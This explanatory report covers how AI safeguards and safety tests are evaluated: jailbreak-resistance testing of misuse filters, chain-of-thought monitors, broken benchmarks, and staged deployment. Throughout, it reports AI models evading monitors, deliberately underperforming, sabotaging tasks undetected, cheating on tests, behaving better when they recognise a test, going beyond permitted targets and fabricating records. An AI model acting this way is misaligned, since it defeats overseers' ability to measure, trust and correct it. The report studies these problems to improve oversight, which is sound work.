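AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) proposes a five-step procedure for evaluating misuse safeguards, the technical measures that stop people from obtaining harmful help from a model. The first step is to state what the safeguards must do. A policy that users "are not allowed" to mount cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from using the model to do so. The developer should also state which kinds of attacker it has in mind and what it assumes about them. For the payment company, a fraudster who sends invoices from outside is a different kind of attacker from an employee who knows the threshold.

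In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards. Some, such as filters, act within the system. Others keep certain people from getting access, and a third group keeps the first two effective over time. The payment company would list its monitor, its rules on who may send invoices, and its schedule for updating the monitor as fraud methods change.

The developer then gathers evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. This evidence can come from experts who try to defeat the safeguards, existing test sets and automated attacks. AISI wants outsiders to collect some of the evidence or assess what the developer has collected.

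The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments, since people keep finding new attacks. One example is Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays people who find serious weaknesses in the filters on models already in use. One of its stated aims is continuous assessment.

Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to. AISI suggests asking outsiders to critique this justification and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

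*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, the paper summarized here, comes with a template of questions for developers. If several developers answered the same questions, outsiders could compare their safeguards more easily. But the procedure sets no limit on how often a safeguard may fail, so a developer can follow all five steps and still accept a weak result. In May 2025, AISI published a follow-up, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which works through an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

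### Hours of expert effort

A misuse filter's miss rate against people who adapt depends on how hard they try. AISI therefore measures effort by recording how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer most of the forbidden questions in a subject.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to defeat the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to defeat the second's. They have found a universal jailbreak for every system they have tested. In a more recent test, they got past the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

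These figures don't show a general trend. Biological misuse is among the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of AISI's attack-testing team, describes a model that took about five hours to defeat on biological questions but only 10 minutes on other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download also take far less time to defeat than well-defended closed ones, partly because users can remove the filter. More capable models don't reliably have stronger safeguards either. AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack and found that capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation. Resistance seems to depend on how much work a developer puts into its defences.

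Expert effort has an advantage over a percentage as a measure, because it can be compared with what an attacker stands to gain. Seven hours of skilled work would deter a curious teenager, but it would be worth it to a fraudster who could steal $10,000 with each payment.

The time experts take to break a filter has weaknesses as a standard measure. It depends on who the experts are and what tools they have, and AISI announced an automated technique in February 2026 that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. It also measures only the first attacker's time. Once somebody publishes a successful attack, anyone can copy it. That partly explains the 10 minutes in AISI's first test, where the expert used a weakness that was already public. The second test required a new one. A usable standard would have to specify the testers' skill, tools and prior knowledge, and what counts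 as success. It should also count the testers who failed, because the fastest time tends to fall as more people try, even if the filter is no weaker.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented misuse filter is Anthropic's. The company writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution, and uses an AI model to generate many examples of each. It then trains classifiers on those examples to screen requests and answers. The answer classifier updates its score as the model writes, so it can stop an answer before it is finished.

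Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it for up to $15,000 each. About 183 actively participated over two months. They had to find a single approach that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent about 4,720 hours in total, with a range of 3,242 to 7,417, based partly on the hours they reported.

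Nobody succeeded on all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no single report contained successful answers to more than five. In one report that seemed at first to have defeated the filter completely, the filter had correctly flagged the answer, but a software error let some of the text through afterwards. A test of the classifier alone would have missed this error.

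The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chatbot, which made it far too strict to use. An improved version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased computing costs by 23.7 per cent. But the thousands of hours of attack testing were on the prototype. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved version on automated attacks, which succeeded 86 per cent of the time without the filter and 4.4 per cent of the time with it.

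A public trial in February 2025 showed how much a fixed test set can leave out. Anthropic's own account, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a guarded model. The filter held for five days, but by the end of the seventh, four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the trial favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader gave them feedback and the company didn't update the filter during the week. However, real attackers may have more than a week.

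*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's researchers in January 2026, describes a successor that judges each answer together with the request that produced it, which the older filter did not do. The first stage uses very little computing power to check the model's internal activity, and flags about 5.5 per cent of conversations for a second classifier that needs more. The second stage reduces false alarms, but it checks only the conversations that the first stage flags, so the first stage has to flag conversations even on weak evidence. The two stages work in different ways, and their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers.

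| | Prototype, 2025 | Improved version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | About 4,720 hours by people | Automated attacks | About 1,736 hours by people |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Success rate fell from 86% to 4.4% | One high-risk weakness, no universal jailbreak |
| Refusals | About 44% of traffic | 0.38 points more than without the filter | 0.05% of traffic |
| Added computing cost | Too high for practical use | 23.7% | 3.5% of the older design's added cost |

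The fall in refusals from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent overstates the improvement, because a version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues measured it themselves. The saving in computing is much clearer. If the older design still added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1 per cent.

The evidence on security is thinner. Testers found 13 high-risk weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and one in the new system in 198,000. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about four. If the new system were no better, testers would still find one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in an interim version during its bounty programme, but outside experts later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. All these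 results come from Anthropic's reports on its own product, although it also had outside bodies, including AISI and its American counterpart, attack various versions.

For the payment company, the two-stage design may be the most useful part. A first monitor that uses little compute could flag 10 per cent of payments, and a slower one could examine those and send only the most suspicious to staff. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, staff would see about 50 false alarms a year instead of 999. The company would have to measure the detection rate of the two stages together, because payments that the first stage passes never reach the second.

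### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a monitor can read this text. For example, an agent might write that an invoice doesn't match the order but that paying it will finish the batch, then send a payment that looks entirely normal. A monitor that saw only the payment would miss the problem. Reasoning can also reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, which lets the monitor catch the problem sooner.

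Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning mentions what matters. OpenAI uses the term monitorability for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, is quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor* and reports tests under two kinds of conditions. In one, the testers do not interfere with the signals the model gives the monitor. In the other, they give the model an incentive to evade the monitor. They then examine what information a monitor needs to catch the model in various scenarios.

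The payment company could run a simple version of this test by collecting 200 cases in which a test agent knowingly paid a wrong invoice. It would run the monitor on them with and without the agent's reasoning, set to the same false-alarm rate both times. If the monitor caught 150 cases without the reasoning and 180 with it, access to the reasoning would have raised the detection rate by 15 percentage points.

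OpenAI's system card for Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes that this held across most lengths of output. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Astra also has more control over what it writes. Forkast reports that it scored 60.9 per cent on OpenAI's measure of that control, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol.

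OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra behaves better overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags came from monitors that depend on the model's reasoning, a model that behaved just as badly but was caught half as often would produce the same result. To distinguish better behaviour from weaker detection, testers would need cases in which they already knew that the model had misbehaved.

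### Whether to rely on written reasoning

The case for using these monitors is mainly practical. They already work on models in use, and OpenAI says they have helped its researchers reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. OpenAI has also seen no sign that Astra hides coded reasoning inside ordinary text. It infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model working through a long problem still has to write the steps down. Paying a false invoice needs very little reasoning, so this would reassure the payment company less than it would a developer worried about an elaborate plot.

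The main argument against relying on these monitors is that finding nothing is weak evidence that there is no problem. AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning openly about deliberately underperforming, but it accepts that its monitor may have missed some cases. It also found that such monitors can become less accurate on harder tasks. Models make more unintentional mistakes on those tasks, and monitors sometimes flag these as deliberate, which raises the number of false alarms.

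Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Astra uses a looped design, which lets a model do more of its work internally before it writes anything. The experts interviewed for Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile". *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year such monitoring will very probably be inadequate for the purposes developers now use it for.

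It makes sense to use the model's reasoning while it is available, but to set pass marks without it. The payment company could require its monitor to catch 99 in 100 harmful instructions from the invoices and actions alone, and count anything the reasoning adds as a margin. It would also need to repeat the comparison with and without reasoning whenever the developer replaced the model, because a new model could shrink that margin without changing anything else the company can see. OpenAI doesn't rely on reasoning alone either. Business Today describes a first layer of monitoring that looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, before other models read its reasoning and tool use.

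Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI has since moved some way towards this, proposing in an essay of 30 November 2026 (reported in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*) that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, and that the criteria for the first should focus on whether models can still be monitored. To apply such a rule, somebody would have to decide how much misbehaviour a monitor must detect, at what false-alarm rate, and whether the model is trying to evade it during the test.

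## Whether the tests measure what they claim

A rule that lets a developer proceed once a model reaches a certain score depends on the test working. Engineers check a pressure gauge against a known pressure before relying on it, and again at regular intervals. AI tests are seldom checked this way, although a faulty test can pass a dangerous system or fail a safe one.

Construct validity is how well a test's score reflects the property the test claims to measure. If the payment company's testers made all their false invoices with one program that left slightly wider margins than real suppliers do, a monitor could catch 99 per cent of them by detecting the margins. The company would then mistake sensitivity to margins for the ability to detect fraud.

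Psychologists developed checks for this problem because nobody can directly measure properties such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies two of them to AI. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, and tests of different abilities should agree less closely. If the company's fraud test ranked five monitors in the same order as a test of reading blurred scans, but in a different order from another fraud test, the company's test would probably be measuring reading.

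Predictive validity is how well a test score predicts behaviour in use. The company could run all five monitors on the same six months of real invoices and check whether the monitor with the best test score missed the fewest false invoices.

A result is reproducible if other testers who follow the same protocol get it too. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports reproducing OpenAI's published scores for GPT-5.4 on a coding test. But OpenAI's audit found that about 30 per cent of the test's tasks were faulty, so a score can be reproducible without being valid.

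### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well researchers establish construct validity. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for work on language model benchmarks. After an AI model screened the articles, 29 experts read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, an expert recorded what the benchmark claimed to measure, what tasks it used, how it scored them and what evidence supported the claim.

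Nearly every article had at least one weakness. About 78 per cent defined the property they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the articles gave margins of error or used statistical tests to compare models, and only about half offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

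Many researchers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on those questions wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024. It leaves out tests that companies released without peer review, including many of the safety tests developers rely on. Two reviewers read 46 of the articles, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), so the percentages are approximate.

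Of the eight recommendations by Bean and colleagues, testing side skills separately would be especially useful to the payment company. If the monitor misses a false invoice, the company should know whether the monitor could read it. A better scanner would fix a reading problem, but it wouldn't help if the monitor read the invoice correctly and still failed to flag it.

### Broken test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model writes a correction to the code, and hidden tests check whether it works. Experts screened the problems for faults in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 of them, which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem.

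Of the 138 problems examined, 82 (59.4 per cent) had serious faults. Often the hidden tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so correct solutions failed. Those 82 are about 16 per cent of the whole set. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84 per cent. The best reported score was 80.9 per cent, which left almost no room to tell a good model from a better one.

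The set had also leaked into training data. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce the original solution or exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that human-supervised AI agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks to be broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

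Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80 per cent must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so lax that they accept an incomplete solution. The faults therefore raise some scores and lower others, so adding a fixed number of points cannot correct for them.

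Even a few bad items matter when the pass mark is strict. The payment company's controls must catch all 2,995 false invoices to pass. If someone has labelled three genuine invoices as false, perfect controls will let those three through and fail the test. An accountant should check the labels, starting with every invoice that the controls "missed".

### The software around the model

Testers connect a model to a test with software called a harness. It passes the task to the model, carries out the model's actions and controls how much of the earlier work the model can still see. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules an agent has to work out for itself, shows how much the harness can affect the results.

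ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports different scores for the same model under two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With that harness, it scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

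Both results are legitimate. The Standard harness is better for comparing models on equal terms, and the other is closer to what Astra can do with the tools its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two harnesses causes confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's own Standard harness score, 62.7 per cent.

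A company choosing a payment agent needs to test the agent in the software that will run it, with the same memory settings and bank connection, and doesn't need either kind of score.

### Failing to draw out what a model can do

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent after the company turned on settings that retain reasoning and condense long conversations. The official harness had been discarding the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every time.

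OpenAI has an interest in high scores on a puzzle test. On a test of dangerous skills, a developer has an incentive to score low, and might be content with a harness that drew out only a third of what the model could do. Outside testers may not have time to notice that the score is too low. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before its release. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

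Testers can't prove that they have found everything a model can do, but they can record how its score changed as they put in more work. If the score was still rising when they ran out of time, it is only a lower bound, and whoever decides on the release should assume that the model can do more.

### Exploited scoring

Some models raise their scores by exploiting faults in a test instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR detected a higher rate of such cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR's estimate of the model's 50 per cent time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted the cheating attempts.

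| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores and the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

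Counting a cheating attempt as a failure probably understates a model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the task without cheating, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR usually counts it as a failure, which makes results comparable across models, but a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities might want to see both scores. Testers should choose the rule before they see the results, and report the amount of cheating separately because it shows how the model behaves.

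Cheating can also make a public ranking unreliable. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, dropped the coding test SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### How testers detect evaluation awareness

Even a test with none of these faults can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explains that a model might deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous capabilities to avoid restrictions. In a test of behaviour, it might act more honestly or cooperatively than it would in use.

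The simplest way to detect whether a model recognizes that it is being tested is to read its written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. This misses any recognition that the model doesn't write down. Developers can also look for internal activity that accompanies recognition, which requires access to the model itself. Without that access, testers can give the model the same task twice, once with a sign that it is a test and once without, and compare what it does.

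Rates of evaluation awareness were still fairly low in 2025. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said in a November talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), that awareness had risen from 1 or 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models.

Apollo and OpenAI had by then shown that a model's awareness of being tested could change a safety result. They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to follow rules against covert actions, such as secretly pursuing an aim the user hadn't set. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that such actions fell from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. Covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed those remarks and let the model continue, and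 decreased when they inserted similar remarks into reasoning that had none. So some of the improvement depended on the models believing they were in a test. Hobbhahn suggests that the models may still have recognised the test to some extent after the remarks were deleted, in which case the experiment may understate the effect.

By late 2026, awareness of being tested was much more common. For Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report that accompanied the model's release, an investigator examined the model's internal activity in each test conversation, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's conversations reached that level, compared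 with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of what the awareness did. A reader learns that it affected choices in 43 per cent of conversations, but not whether the model then behaved better or worse, or by how much. This is a fair criticism, since nobody can adjust a safety score without knowing the direction of the error.

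A small experiment on another Anthropic model suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but forbidden short cut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which took the short cut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The figures come from one artificial task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

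The problem extends beyond American developers. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the ability to detect safety tests in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Older and smaller models also react to signs of observation. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which researchers told each of ten models either that its answers might be monitored or that they wouldn't be. Compliance with a rule differed by 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model.

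### Why a clean result then proves less

If the payment agent sends no harmful payments in 3,000 trials, the company would conclude by the 3/*n* rule that the agent's rate of harmful payments is at most about 1 in 1,000. But if the agent recognised the test in 80 per cent of the trials, and always behaves well when it does, only the other 600 trials are evidence about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises to 1 in 200 (3 ÷ 600). At 99 per cent recognition, only 30 trials would count, and the bound would be 1 in 10. The company also can't be sure which trials to discard, because the agent may not reveal that it recognised the test.

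Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations, drawn from anonymised records of the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points.

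The test measured whether a model heeds warnings it comes across while working. The models wrote that they were in a test in 57 to 84 per cent of the test runs, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of the real cases. Their beliefs about the test's purpose mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that they should heed the warning, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, presumably because a planted warning can look like such an instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases and real cases match only roughly, and six models is a small sample.

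A company can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by subtracting a standard amount from every good score, because the same test may score one model too high and another too low.

METR finds Sol's cheating partly reassuring because Sol misbehaved in plain view and OpenAI noticed. METR reasons that a model with worse tendencies would probably have been noticed too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might worry more, because the model might have learned to escape detection. This is reasonable, but it leaves a developer with no result that would count as good news. The developer therefore needs separate evidence of what its tests can detect.

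### Realistic tests, internal measurements and records of use

One response to evaluation awareness is to make tests harder to distinguish from ordinary work. OpenAI has built tests from its own incidents. One, based on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI also says, in a separate account of a long-running model that misbehaved inside the company, that improving the model's results on tests drawn from incidents led to safer behaviour in use. Few tests have such evidence of predictive validity, though in this case it comes only from the developer.

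Test scenarios are hard to keep realistic. Infobae reports that even a simulation built from real conversations can be recognizable as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers, and that an environment that convinces one generation of models may not convince the next. Astra's result of zero is impressive only if the model took the scenario for real work.

The payment company can disguise its tests more easily than a frontier developer can. It can mix test invoices into the agent's normal work and set the gateway to hold the resulting payments, so the agent sees its usual mailbox, supplier register and bank connection. The invoices can be copies of last year's with one detail changed, since an invented supplier with an implausible address would be easier to recognise as a test.

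Developers can also suppress the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see what the model does. Hua describes Anthropic doing this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, after finding that the model's awareness of being tested had grown during the later stages of training. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made that model more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than two older models did without it.

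These experiments directly estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested improves its score, an estimate cheema finds missing for Mythos 5.2. But changing a model's internal activity may affect more than its beliefs about being tested. Researchers should therefore also suppress unrelated activity of similar strength and check that this doesn't change the behaviour in the same way.

The most direct check is to compare test results with records of actual use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. This works only after people have started using the model, so it can't support the decision to release it, but it can show which tests should inform the next decision. OpenAI also gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for misbehaviour, and Infobae reports that these agents have caught models fabricating records without telling the user. Such searches can find problems that nobody thought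 to test for, but they don't show how often misbehaviour occurs, because the agents are deliberately looking for it.

### Planting faults that a test should find

Software engineers have long measured a test's sensitivity by deliberately putting faults into a program and seeing whether the test detects them. The payment company could make 20 weakened copies of its monitor, including one that ignores changed bank details and one that stops checking after 200 invoices. If two copies pass, the test has at least two blind spots.

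Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed the method in the 1970s. If testers find 18 of 20 planted faults and 9 real ones along the way, the estimated number of real faults is

9 × 20 ÷ 18 = 10

so about one real fault is still hidden. The estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. They are usually easier, because people plant the kinds of fault they can imagine, and the true number remaining is then higher.

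Developers can apply the same idea to a whole model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Exercises like this strengthen METR's argument, because a clean result on a new model is stronger evidence if the developer's tests regularly catch models trained to misbehave quietly.

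### Secret test items

The easiest way to prevent test questions from leaking is to keep them from developers. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on private data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a closed environment where developers voluntarily submit models and NIST scores them all in the same way. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* contrasts this with public leaderboards, whose questions developers can often obtain.

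The programme's first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none tests an agent or a safety control. But a standard regime could use the same arrangement for tests involving false invoices or attacks on a misuse filter.

New questions also help reveal how much of an old test has leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues mention GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests they had already seen some of the originals.

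Secrecy makes faults harder to find, though. Engineers could audit the SWE-bench sets because the problems and hidden tests were open to inspection. If 30 per cent of the items in a secret test were broken, a developer whose system failed could not prove it. The body that runs the test could let outside reviewers inspect the items in confidence, and publish old items as it replaces them.

### The same test in several laboratories

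Chemists check a measuring method by sending identical samples to several laboratories, and AI testers can do the same with a model. If three laboratories test one monitor on the same 1,000 false invoices and count 10, 12 and 31 misses, chance probably doesn't explain the third result. Perhaps that laboratory scanned the invoices at a lower resolution. If so, the testers have learned that resolution affects the result, and the protocol should specify it.

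Government AI institutes have begun to test models jointly. In November 2024, members of the international network of AI institutes ran their first joint exercise, testing one of Meta's Llama models on general knowledge, on whether its answers were supported by a given text, and on performance in several languages. The network's later exercises covered agents, which are harder to test consistently because the effects of small differences in tools and instructions can accumulate over many steps. NIST also lists a joint exercise between the American and British institutes.

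In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models (OpenAI, 2025). This can expose weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss, but it can't show whether a test is reproducible. To check that, both companies would have to run the same test on the same model and compare the results.

Agreement between laboratories does not guarantee that their findings are valid, because a model that recognises the test in all of them will give them all the same misleading result.

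### Checking a test against what happens later

The payment company can eventually compare its test result with the monitor's actual misses. If the test was right, the monitor should miss about one harmful instruction a year. The company can count the misses from the payments that the register check stopped and those that staff or suppliers discovered later. If there were five in a year, the chance of so many under the tested rate would be about 0.3 per cent. In that case, either the test was too easy or the invoices have changed, and the company should stop relying on the old figure until it knows which.

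For each incident, testers should check whether an existing test covered the situation and how the system did on it. If no test covered it, they need a new one. If the system had passed a relevant test, they need to find out why the test missed the problem, and adding more cases of the same kind probably won't help.

Comparing a test's results with real incidents is quickest for common, minor harms. A company that sees 100 harmful instructions a year can learn within months that its test is wrong. A developer testing for a catastrophe may have no incidents to compare, so it has to rely on planted faults, secret test items and repeated testing by others.

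## Testing from training to use, and after incidents

A single test just before release misses dangers that arise earlier or later. A model in training already runs code and uses tools. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so no release test would have applied to it. After release, the developer updates the model, customers connect new tools and fraudsters change their methods, until the system in use is no longer the one that testers approved. A testing regime therefore needs tests at several stages, and a failure at any stage must be able to return the system to an earlier one.

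### From training to withdrawal

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. This is the company's own account, but it is specific enough to serve as an example. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or hold back the release.

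During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment (a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm by itself. Models at this stage haven't had the safety training or reviews that a release requires. Researchers use them on a larger scale than customers do, in one case running 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

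OpenAI then lets its staff use the model for real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Beforehand, testers check whether the model gets round restrictions and replay records of past coding work to see how it tends to behave. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that OpenAI required an alignment test before wider internal use of GPT-6 Astra.

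Before general release, OpenAI attacks the model with automated tools, publishes its results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behaviour has changed. After release, AI agents and human reviewers search for misuse, including patterns visible only across several accounts.

A full regime needs a few more stages than OpenAI's three.

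| Stage | What to test | What permits the next step | What forces a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Isolation, monitors, and the rate of misbehaviour as training proceeds | Isolation survives attack, and the trained model passes its behaviour tests | The model gets outside its limits, or misbehaviour rises |
| Internal use | Behaviour in real work, and misuse filters | A set period with every serious alert explained | An alert reveals behaviour that the tests missed |
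| Limited release | The system in customers' own software | Live results agree with the tests | Customers find a kind of failure that nobody had tested |
| General release | Samples of real use, and repeated attacks on the safeguards | Continued use depends on passing each repeat | A safeguard falls below its pass mark |
| Update | Everything the change could have affected | The new version passes and is no worse on the old tests | The new version fails, so the old one stays in use |
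| Withdrawal | Whether any copy still runs or any key still works | Nothing still depends on the system | A forgotten copy turns up |

The payment company could first let its agent draft payments for staff to send, then let it pay a few long-standing suppliers, and later let it pay everyone. A limited release is too small to prove reliability, because a trial of 5,000 payments would test the controls against only about five harmful instructions. But staff would find out whether real invoices resemble the ones in the tests.

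OpenAI has had to pause training more than once. In August it began a two-week pause in training models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while the company used smaller runs to test the safeguards. After a model in training reached the internet on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It then blocked the model's route to the internet at two independent layers.

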